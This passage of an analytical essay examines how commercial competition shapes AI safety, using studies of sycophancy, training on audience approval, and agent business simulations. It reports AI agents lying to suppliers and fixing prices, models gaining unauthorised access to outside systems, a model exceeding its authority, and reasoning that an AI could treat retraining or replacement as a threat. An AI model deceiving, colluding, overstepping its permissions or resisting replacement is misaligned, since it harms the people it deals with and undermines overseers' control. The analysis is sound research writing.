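Users' complaints ended the most blatant flattery but had less effect on milder forms. OpenAI went back to its March version, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries include among the versions that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. In August it released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back on delusions, but some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

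The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Some of these people might have had a crisis anyway, so we can't tell from these cases how many crises the chatbot caused. An angry teenager who gets instant agreement has little reason to complain, so it is much harder for a company to learn about this kind of harm than about excessive praise for a silly business idea.

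### What people prefer in experiments

Controlled studies support the assumption that people rate flattery highly. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 Reddit forum posts in which, according to a vote by readers, the writer was in the wrong. In 51 percent of cases on average, eleven leading models responded that the writer was not in the wrong.

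The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Some talked to a sycophantic version, which endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the others talked to a version that endorsed them less often. On seven-point scales, people who used the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and half a point lower on willingness to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

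In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the agreeable one, well above the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

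The same team ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, some of whom talked to an assigned chatbot every other day about personal matters. People assigned the sycophantic version ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those assigned the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. They still kept rating their chatbot's conversations as more helpful, and felt more understood by it as the weeks went on.

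This result weakens the case for relying on longer-term satisfaction. Late ratings help in the business-plan example because a failed business reveals the bad advice. Someone whose chatbot wrongly took their side in a quarrel may never find out, so even after three weeks their rating can favour the chatbot that misled them. The effects in this study are small and three weeks is a short time, but training uses so many comparisons between answers that a preference too weak for any one user to notice can still influence what the model learns.

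Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might distort a person's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. In one pattern, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged. Some people who had sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it and felt that the words weren't theirs.

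Severe distortion of beliefs was possible in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got more thumbs-up than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, and found that it sometimes gave the more distorting answer a higher score, even though its developers had trained it to reward honesty and harmlessness. The ratings data are observational, and a person who wants a script and gets one will be pleased but might have made an equally bad decision without it.

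### Training models to win customers, voters and attention

A developer could go further and train directly on sales. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote competing messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then simulated 20 people with different personalities, who each gave their thoughts and picked a favourite.

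In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the message most of the audience preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the audience preferred the trained model 55 percent of the time.

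| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** gain in win rate | 0.5 points | 5.9 points |
| Pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| **Elections:** gain in win rate | 3.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Statements with disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Statements with populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| **Social media:** gain in win rate | 7.5 points | 2.4 points |
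| Posts with disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Posts that encourage unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harmful content rose in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description never mentioned the material. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the news story had reported at least 78.

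Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Llama's misleading pitches rose by 14 percent, or about one more misleading pitch in every 300. The best-known figure, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media, comes from Qwen alone, and Llama's disinformation fell by 29 percent in the same market. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with the 14 percent rise in deception, but the two numbers come from different training methods.

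Qwen's sales results fit poorly with the idea of a trade-off between honesty and sales. Its misleading pitches rose by 40 percent with text feedback and 57 percent with the simpler method, but its win rate hardly changed in either case. Some of the rise may therefore be a side effect of fine-tuning rather than of competing for customers. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would help separate the two effects.

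El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), almost exactly the same rate as the simulated customers. But these people only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. They did not spend any money, so none of them could receive the wrong product and leave an angry review. A real seller would face some such complaints, so the experiment probably overstates how much deception would survive in a market for watch cases. The overstatement is probably smaller for politics and news, where readers seldom learn that a particular claim was false.

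### Agents that run a business

A customer can also create pressure to deceive by telling a trained model to make money. *Vending-Bench 2*, a test of AI agents by the company Andon Labs, gives a model $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to earn as much as it can. The test ranks models by their final bank balance, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with about $15,500.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the newest results, from September. Each model ran the business alone six times, and the three then competed at the same location in four games.

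| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in competition | How it deceived suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Hid duplicate shipments, as a written policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Invented price histories and misstated agreed terms |

None of the three models colluded with its rivals, though several earlier models had. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports other simulations in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. These samples are so small that a gap this wide would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to collude.

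Knowing the law did not reliably prevent collusion. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed price floors. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. Breaking a cartel agreement benefits customers, but Opus 5 paid them a total of only $8.54 in refunds across six rounds of competition.

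It isn't clear that dishonesty raises earnings in these tests. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics against a model that lied to suppliers and refused refunds, though the report relies on a post by Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* points the other way, reporting that Opus 4.8 dropped most of its predecessors' misconduct, apart from some price-fixing, and earned less. But at its highest effort setting, it also had to condense its memory more than twice as often as the model before it, which could explain the lower earnings even if honesty did not reduce them.

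These tests measure how a model behaves when told to maximise profit, not how training for profit would change it. The score also counts only money. A real supplier could sue a customer who kept goods without paying, and a model may behave worse when it thinks it is playing a game. Even so, a business that gives an agent a sales target and checks only the balance would create similar conditions. Misconduct has also risen as well as fallen between releases only months apart.

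### What this implies for transformative AI

Flattery and false advertising are good evidence that training a stronger system on commercial scores will produce some behavior that nobody asked for. A more capable system can find more ways to raise its score. The watch-case model could only write a false sentence, but an agent that also negotiates contracts and keeps the accounts can deceive people in ways that need an auditor to uncover.

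These results are much weaker evidence that such a system would seek power or resist control. A chatbot that flatters people gives in to them too easily, which looks more like the opposite problem. The two problems would be connected if training for commercial success made a model less honest in general. El and Zou cite experiments by Betley and colleagues in which models trained on narrow, unsafe data began to behave harmfully in unrelated situations. But El and Zou tested their models only on the tasks they were trained for, so it is still unknown whether a model that learns to exaggerate a product's qualities also becomes less truthful about other things, such as its own mistakes.

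OpenAI caught the problem with GPT-4o within days because anyone can recognise absurd praise. A fault that users and testers could not recognise would also raise the training score and do well in the trial, but nobody would complain. We should expect more such faults as AI systems take on work that their users can't judge. A company that relies on approval to find them would be using the same signal that produced them.

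### Competition and human supervision

Commercial pressure affects which AI systems companies copy and how closely they watch them, as well as how they train them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition between companies would act on AI somewhat like natural selection. The systems that win business would spread, and those may be the ones that act with the least supervision and gather the most influence, whether or not anyone planned it.

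In a hypothetical example, an insurer's AI decides each claim for $1, and human review adds $5. Each mistake costs the insurer $200. The AI makes mistakes on 4 percent of claims by itself and 1 percent with review. The insurer keeps its reviewers because review lowers the average cost of a claim from $9 to $8.

Then a better model halves both error rates. A claim now costs the insurer $5 without review and $7 with it, so the insurer drops its reviewers. Mistakes rise from 1 to 2 percent of claims, even though the AI is twice as reliable. If each mistake also costs the claimant $300 that the insurer never pays, review would still be cheaper overall, at $8.50 per claim against $11 without it. But an insurer that kept its reviewers for this reason would have to charge more than its rivals.

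In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues described a scenario they called gradual disempowerment, in which decisions like this one add up across society. As Sharma and colleagues summarise it, AI displaces people from more and more roles in the economy and culture. Because the economy and culture then need people less, people lose the ability to keep them in line with human values. This can happen without any AI rebelling. Sharma and colleagues expect teams of people and AI to come first. If a person who lets an AI make the judgments produces more than a person working alone, the economy may favour work that doesn't reflect the values of anyone on the team.

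The usual reply is that customers demand reliability, and the insurer's case partly supports this. The company kept paying for supervision as long as its own losses justified the expense, but greater reliability also made it profitable to stop.

Another objection is that the comparison with natural selection is misleading, because people choose which systems to build and buy. Farmers have bred animals for docility for thousands of years, and companies can likewise select for honesty and obedience. The change from the April version of GPT-4o to GPT-5 is a modest example. Such selection works for traits that the breeder can observe and wants to pay for. It works less well if buyers cannot tell an obedient system from one that behaves well only when checked, or if they prefer a less obedient system because it gets more done.

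Critics can also point out that people who lose their jobs to AI can still vote. They could vote to tax AI companies, require human review in some decisions, or forbid automation where it does too much harm. The insurer's problem disappears if the law makes every insurer keep its reviewers. I expect this argument to hold for visible harms in a working democracy. It is less certain if a government gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies and little from workers' wages, since it then has more to lose by offending those companies.

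### Whether people would threaten an AI they depend on

Dependence on AI might also remove one reason for conflict. The economist Joshua Gans makes this argument in response to the fear that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone because it saw humanity as a threat to its existence. He argues that people value AI too much to slow it down now, and would have no reason to threaten it later for the same reason. An AI that understood this would have no need to strike first. The danger would return only if AI stopped being economically valuable.

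The argument is a good answer to the scenario it addresses, in which an AI attacks to protect itself. It does not cover an AI that seeks land, energy or computing power for its own purposes and finds people in the way. Gans thinks the significant risks come earlier, when AI is already strong enough for malicious people to do harm with it.

It also treats AI as a single thing that people either keep or destroy, whereas companies decide about one model at a time. If a model earns $10 billion a year and its successor would earn $15 billion on the same chips, the company replaces it, however much the world values AI as a whole. Companies also retrain valuable models to make them more valuable. A system that cared about its own survival, or about keeping its present goals, could therefore see ordinary commercial behaviour as a threat.

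The argument is reassuring only if people continue to find AI too valuable to shut down. But then they would also hesitate to shut down a system that had started to do harm, which is the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

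## What competition has done to safety in other industries

In 2025 Bengio could find no direct studies of how much AI companies invest in safety, so both sides of the argument rely on evidence from older industries. People who think competition endangers the public can cite airlines that had more accidents when profits fell, while their opponents can cite nuclear plants that seemed to become safer after they entered competitive markets. These results depended on conditions that AI companies may not share.

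### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether airlines have more accidents when they are short of money. She compared the yearly accidents of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins in the previous year, meaning the share of revenue left after operating costs. Using the earlier margin helps separate cause from effect, since a crash also lowers profits in the year it happens. She allowed for differences in flight length, experience and foreign routes, and for Alaska's harsh conditions.

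In Rose's data, an airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference, had about 7 percent fewer accidents the following year. For an average airline in the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. If there were no real link, chance would produce one at least this strong about one time in 14. When Rose compared each airline only with its own long-run average, the link became stronger and the estimate more precise. This makes it harder to argue that the link exists only because good managers achieve both high profits and few accidents.

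The link was strongest among small airlines, where the same rise in margin went with about a fifth fewer accidents when each airline was compared with its own average. The six largest airlines, which included American, Delta and United, showed no clear link. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that safety inspectors may leave them less freedom to skimp on safety.

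The study's main weakness for this debate is that it measures profits, not competition. Rose says her results are not evidence for or against the 1978 deregulation of American airlines. In a separate review, she describes the fear at the time that airlines' good safety records had depended on the old rules, which suppressed price competition. Her accident data show no rise in risk after deregulation. Accident rates fell by about 7 percent a year over the whole period, so an average year of general progress reduced them about as much as the 7.6-point rise in margin.

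BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes a later analysis by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 percent by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, an accident was 7 percent less likely. This may be because a small saving on safety matters most to a company that is just short of its target. If so, higher profits would not make a company safer when its targets rise with them.

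### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

From the late 1990s, American utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared how safety changed at these reactors and at those the utilities kept. In a summary of the research, Hausman reports that the sold plants had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer "initiating events" (unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction), and that their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

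Hausman's explanation is that a competitive plant loses a lot of money when it shuts down. Suppose a reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day and earns $20 on each after running costs. A 30-day shutdown then costs $14.4 million in lost profit. If a $3 million repair lowers the chance of that shutdown by 25 percentage points, it saves the company $3.6 million on average, so the company makes the repair. A utility whose customers cover its costs whether or not the reactor runs has less reason to make the repair.

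The incentive can fail when the price of electricity drops. In the same example, if the plant earns only $10 per megawatt-hour, the repair saves $1.8 million and the company skips it, even though it would benefit the public just as much. Hausman warns that her results may not hold for a plant that is about to close. They also depend on a regulator that can shut down unsafe plants, because without one a plant could keep earning money after a safety failure.

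*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) reanalysed the effect of the sales on emergency shutdowns. After correcting several problems with data and methods, it found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant when it excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to these issues in *Comment*. The case that competition made reactors safer is therefore weak, but neither side found that it made them more dangerous.

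Reported events are an imperfect measure of safety. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring of French nuclear stations led managers to follow the reporting rules more closely but not to take more care. A plant that reports less will look safer than it is, although emergency shutdowns are hard to hide.

Safety varies widely between companies even in dangerous industries with strict rules, as Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen point out in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*.

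None of this research measures the risk of a meltdown. Hausman has to assume that plants with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a disaster. She adds that limited liability gives a plant's owners too little incentive to prevent one.

### Inspectors whose customers want to pass

Vehicle inspection shows the effect of competition more directly. New York State requires emissions tests, licenses private garages to do them, and fixes the price, so a garage cannot win customers by charging less. Drivers want to pass, and garages want them to come back for repairs. Failing a car made its owner 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

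*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages and other facilities between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Since about 7 percent of cars fail, each extra competitor led facilities to pass roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The effect of the first competitor was probably about three times as large.

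Several details suggest cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes before the test, which the rules made easier for cars from before model year 2001. An extra competitor raised the pass rate by 0.25 percentage points for those older cars and had almost no effect on newer ones. It also had almost no effect on luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. Garages that had opened within the past year responded about four times as strongly to each competitor as established ones.

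The main weakness is that garages choose where to open, so crowded areas may differ in other ways. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot definitively call the effect causal. They compared ordinary garages with ones that don't compete for customers because organisations such as police departments and universities run them for their own vehicles. The pass rate at these non-competing garages fell by about 0.8 points with each extra neighbour, so something other than competition must also affect results in crowded areas. Since this other factor lowered pass rates, it might hide part of the effect of competition.

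New York did supervise its inspectors, carrying out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010. These audits and customers' complaints led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109. Stricter standards do not necessarily solve the problem either. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately after the change.

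Carmakers have cheated on emissions tests. Volkswagen installed devices that detected when a car was being tested and changed how it ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that combined emissions data with measures of how many similar cars buyers could choose from. The research found that fiercer competition leads to more cheating.

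In all these cases, the customer gained from the misconduct and other people breathed the pollution. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own safety auditor is in a similar position to the driver. The comparison fits ordinary AI products less well, because developers can compete on price and quality without breaking any rules.

### Banks and rating agencies

Economists disagree about whether competition makes banks more fragile. One side argues that it does, because it leaves a bank's owners with less to lose. Suppose a bank expects future profits worth $10 billion and could make risky loans that would earn an extra $2 billion if they succeed but have a 20 percent chance of failing and bankrupting the bank. The owners' expected gain is $1.6 billion and their expected loss is $2 billion, so they don't make the loans. If new competitors cut the bank's future profits to $5 billion, the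 expected loss falls to $1 billion and the loans become attractive. Depositors, or the government that insures them, would bear much of the damage if the loans failed.

The opposing argument is about borrowers. A bank with few competitors can charge more for its loans. Businesses that owe more interest must take bigger risks to make a profit, so more of them default. On this view, competition makes banks safer by lowering interest rates. Both effects can happen at once, and we can't tell from theory alone which is larger.

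Credit-rating agencies have a problem more like that of the vehicle inspectors, because companies that issue bonds pay the agencies to rate them. Bennett and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Becker and Milbourn, who found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. The higher ratings gave investors less information about the real risk, and this didn't require anyone to break the law.

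The argument that future profits encourage caution applies only partly to AI companies. A bank can protect its future profits by being careful, but a developer in a race might lose them that way, because a faster competitor could take the market first. A developer with large expected profits therefore has more reason than a failing one both to avoid a ruinous accident and to move quickly.

### Reputation and car recalls

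Reputation could encourage safety in the same way as future profits, if a company with a good name loses more when something goes wrong. *The Liability of Good Reputation* (Rhee and Haunschild, 2006) used recalls in the American car industry to study how markets react to defects. A good reputation might protect a carmaker because people give it the benefit of the doubt, or hurt it because customers expected better. *Well Known or Well Liked* cites the study in support of the view that a good reputation can make a crisis worse.

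Investors may not punish a company for long after a safety incident. *Well Known or Well Liked* gives the example of Tesla, whose share price fell by about 30 percent after a video showed one of its cars on fire. Within a few months, the price had reached new highs.

Research on market reactions measures how severely people punish a defect, but not whether the punishment makes later cars safer. A company that expects a harsh reaction has a reason to build better cars, but also to delay a recall. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (2022), which examines recalls by 22 companies, predicts that news coverage has less effect on a company whose products the press has rated highly.

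An AI developer that advertises its caution could therefore suffer most from a visible failure. It would have a strong reason to prevent such failures and to keep quiet about any that outsiders had not noticed. Developers can withdraw a faulty product faster than a carmaker can, as OpenAI did with an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. But they cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

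### Which conditions hold for AI

The table lists five conditions that helped to keep companies careful in these industries, and judges how far each one holds for AI.

| Condition | Where it held | Everyday AI failures | Rare AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| People notice failures | Air crashes, reactor shutdowns, car defects | Usually, but less often for flattery or subtle errors | Only after it happens |
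| Accidents are frequent enough to learn from | Airlines, car recalls | Yes | No |
| A regulator can stop unsafe operation | Reactors, airlines | Rarely | Rarely |
| A careful company keeps its future profits | Profitable reactors, banks with few competitors | Mostly | Not if a faster competitor takes the market |
| The victims are customers | Airlines, car recalls | Often | Mostly not |

Everyday AI failures resemble airline accidents because they are frequent and often hurt customers, who can switch to a competitor. Rose's results suggest that even when customers can leave, a developer short of money may take less care, especially a small one that attracts little attention from regulators.

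If catastrophes are rare, neither researchers nor customers would have a record to compare. Even with nearly 1,000 accidents in her data, Rose's main result was borderline.

Researchers would have to study smaller failures instead, as Hausman does. This is more reasonable for reactors than for AI, because engineers understand many of the steps by which a malfunction could lead to a meltdown. Engineers know much less about how an AI system's ordinary mistakes relate to a loss of control, so a falling rate of mistakes would be weaker evidence that a catastrophe had become less likely.

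AI regulators also have less power over a company's income than nuclear regulators do. The largest fine under the Illinois law, $3 million, is about what the reactor in the example above would lose in a six-day shutdown at the higher price. Competition may not have harmed nuclear safety because an unsafe plant could not keep earning money, and the Illinois law creates no comparable threat for a developer that makes billions.

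Vehicle inspection is probably the closest comparison for harm to outsiders. Customers get what they want, the victims have no part in the sale, and nobody can easily trace the harm to one garage. The measured effect of competition was small, but it was largest among new businesses struggling to survive. If a catastrophe depends on the most reckless developer, as in Polborn's model, the behaviour of the company under the most pressure matters more than average behaviour.

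Small effects could also be very expensive when the possible harm is large. Suppose competition raises the chance that AI kills everyone by 7 percent, from 1 percent to 1.07 percent. Lower profits had about that large an effect on airline accidents. At $10 million per life, the extra risk to Americans alone would cost about $2.4 trillion. That figure only illustrates the scale, because none of these industries offered a large prize for finishing first, and a race for such a prize could affect safety much more than ordinary competition does.

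## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies rewrote their safety policies, paused training, held back products and asked governments to slow the whole industry down. These decisions are more direct evidence about the competing theories than the behavior of airlines or garages, but there are few of them and most have more than one possible cause.

If competitive pressure outweighs the rewards for safety, we would expect companies to weaken promises that their rivals don't share, cut precautions that outsiders can't see, keep their pauses short and ask for rules that bind everyone. If customers and investors reward safety, we would expect companies to keep their promises whatever their rivals do, and to lose business after a serious accident to rivals that haven't had one.

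### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards it requires. The company said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

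A company under competitive pressure has an obvious reason to write such a clause. If customers paid well for safeguards, OpenAI could advertise its own to win business from a careless rival, and would have no commercial reason to relax them. But a company that cared only about the public might write the same clause. Once criminals can get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict limits on OpenAI's own model protect fewer people, much as in Polborn's model of the most reckless rival. The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expected rivals to influence its safety decisions, but no evidence that it has lowered a safeguard because of them.

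Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for its models. Under version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports.

Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, when everyone's capability is public, the leader takes fewer precautions the smaller its lead.

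Anthropic may also have decided that pausing alone does little good. In Gan's model, a company that holds back alone achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would and loses nearly all its chance of winning. A selfish company and a public-spirited one could therefore both have dropped the pledge because of what their rivals were likely to do.

Market discipline explains Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge less well. Anthropic has built its reputation on safety, so a promise to pause training should have been worth more to it than to any competitor. Some customers may prefer less caution. In the same month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless Anthropic removed limits on military uses of Claude. That dispute was about how customers may use a model, not when to stop training one, so it probably doesn't explain the decision.

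One former employee's account fits the pressure theory. The State of AI, a website, relays a Wall Street Journal interview with Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and left the same year. He called the safety work there sincere but hard to protect when competitors are advancing. He was there for only a few months, but his criticism is more credible because he defended the company's motives.

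### Shorter tests and late documents

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models for dangers from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with an upcoming model. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

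Both explanations may be true. An automated test can check thousands of answers in an afternoon, but people still need time to find dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Companies under competitive pressure are likely to cut back this open-ended search first, because it takes the longest and customers never see it.

Companies have released models before publishing the documents that describe their safety tests. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published the model's safety document in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety document and explained that the model was not at the frontier.

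A company that published its document late may still have run the tests, but customers started using these models without seeing the results. If customers had cared much about the results, each company would have had a commercial reason to publish them on the day of release.

Companies did add some protections that year without a law requiring them. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These safeguards harm a company's competitive position less than months of testing would. Hardly any paying customers want help with such weapons, and a filter that screens a model's answers need not delay its release for long.

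### The training pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had gained access to outside computer systems without permission. Anthropic then stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in the summer, and OpenAI paused some of its work twice.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's first pause to the July incident and to early evidence that its coming model Astra might have critical abilities in cyberattacks. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations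 continued.

After another incident in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. This second pause ended on October 1. It lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Anthropic then announced a different kind of delay on November 30. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company had postponed pre-training of its next flagship model from November to January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a very large dataset. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay.

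| What stopped | Trigger | Length | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models for release | July incident and evidence about Astra | 2 weeks | Ended in August |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same | Until August 28 | Ended |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | September incident | 11 days | Ended on October 1 |
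| Anthropic: pre-training of its next flagship model | Safeguards below the company's new standard | At least 6 weeks | Continuing |

OpenAI says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. It publishes one figure for the alignment tax. Monitoring its models takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored, so monitoring $1 billion worth of activity would cost about $200 million. The tax on the whole company is smaller because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything this way.

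Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. The gap could be due to an externality, since outsiders bore part of the damage, or equally well to ignorance, since OpenAI may not have realised that the other runs were dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports the company's position that the new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the breach.

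The pauses did little to set OpenAI back in the race. Gan calculates that a developer that delays alone by a month would lose about 2.5 percent of its expected payoff because a rival would be more likely to win. OpenAI's two pauses totaled 25 days, so it would have lost roughly 2 percent by that estimate if it had stopped completely, and the pauses were only partial. Astra began to reach customers on September 3, six days after the largest run restarted.

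OpenAI also had private reasons to stop. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered losses might sue. It also reports that METR and Redwood Research, another outside evaluator, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says it has fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

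Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of restraint, because no accident forced it and no rival had agreed to wait. The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety, security and compliance, and is moving more than 100 others. A total of 150 would be about 3 percent of its staff, which the blogger thezvi puts at 5,300 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Smaller research projects continue, and he expects them to make up for part of the lost time.

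The delay is also expensive. Anthropic has committed to paying $69.8 billion within a year, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). About $8 billion of that would fall due in an average six weeks, but only part of it is a cost of waiting, because the company can use the same chips to serve customers or do safety research.

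The delay has less flattering explanations. Anthropic had just raised more than $100 billion, so it could afford to wait. Some of the work also protects its own property, because isolated computing clusters make models harder to steal. Outsiders can't easily tell a safety delay from an ordinary engineering delay. If training starts in January with little change in the safeguards, the engineering explanation will look more likely.

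Employees may have pushed for the delay as well. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, says many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a developer that ignored their concerns might lose them to a competitor or a safety group. The race models leave out this pressure from employees.

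### Releases that companies held back

In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

A race model with a single prize would predict a release, since OpenAI had already paid for the training. Market discipline explains the decision better. A company that gives an agent access to its accounts wants it to follow instructions, so a model that exceeds its authority is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it was losing an upgrade, which is a smaller loss than a first product, and thezvi expected a version 6.2 by late October.

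Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, and he cited the delay while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together. The example is weaker support for his argument because Meta was not the leading company. A company that is behind has less to lose from a delay, and it has a reason to attribute a late product to safety concerns.

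Both cases suggest that companies will hold back a model when they see a fault that customers or regulators would also notice. They provide less evidence about how companies respond to faults that would harm only the public.

### Calls for a common rule

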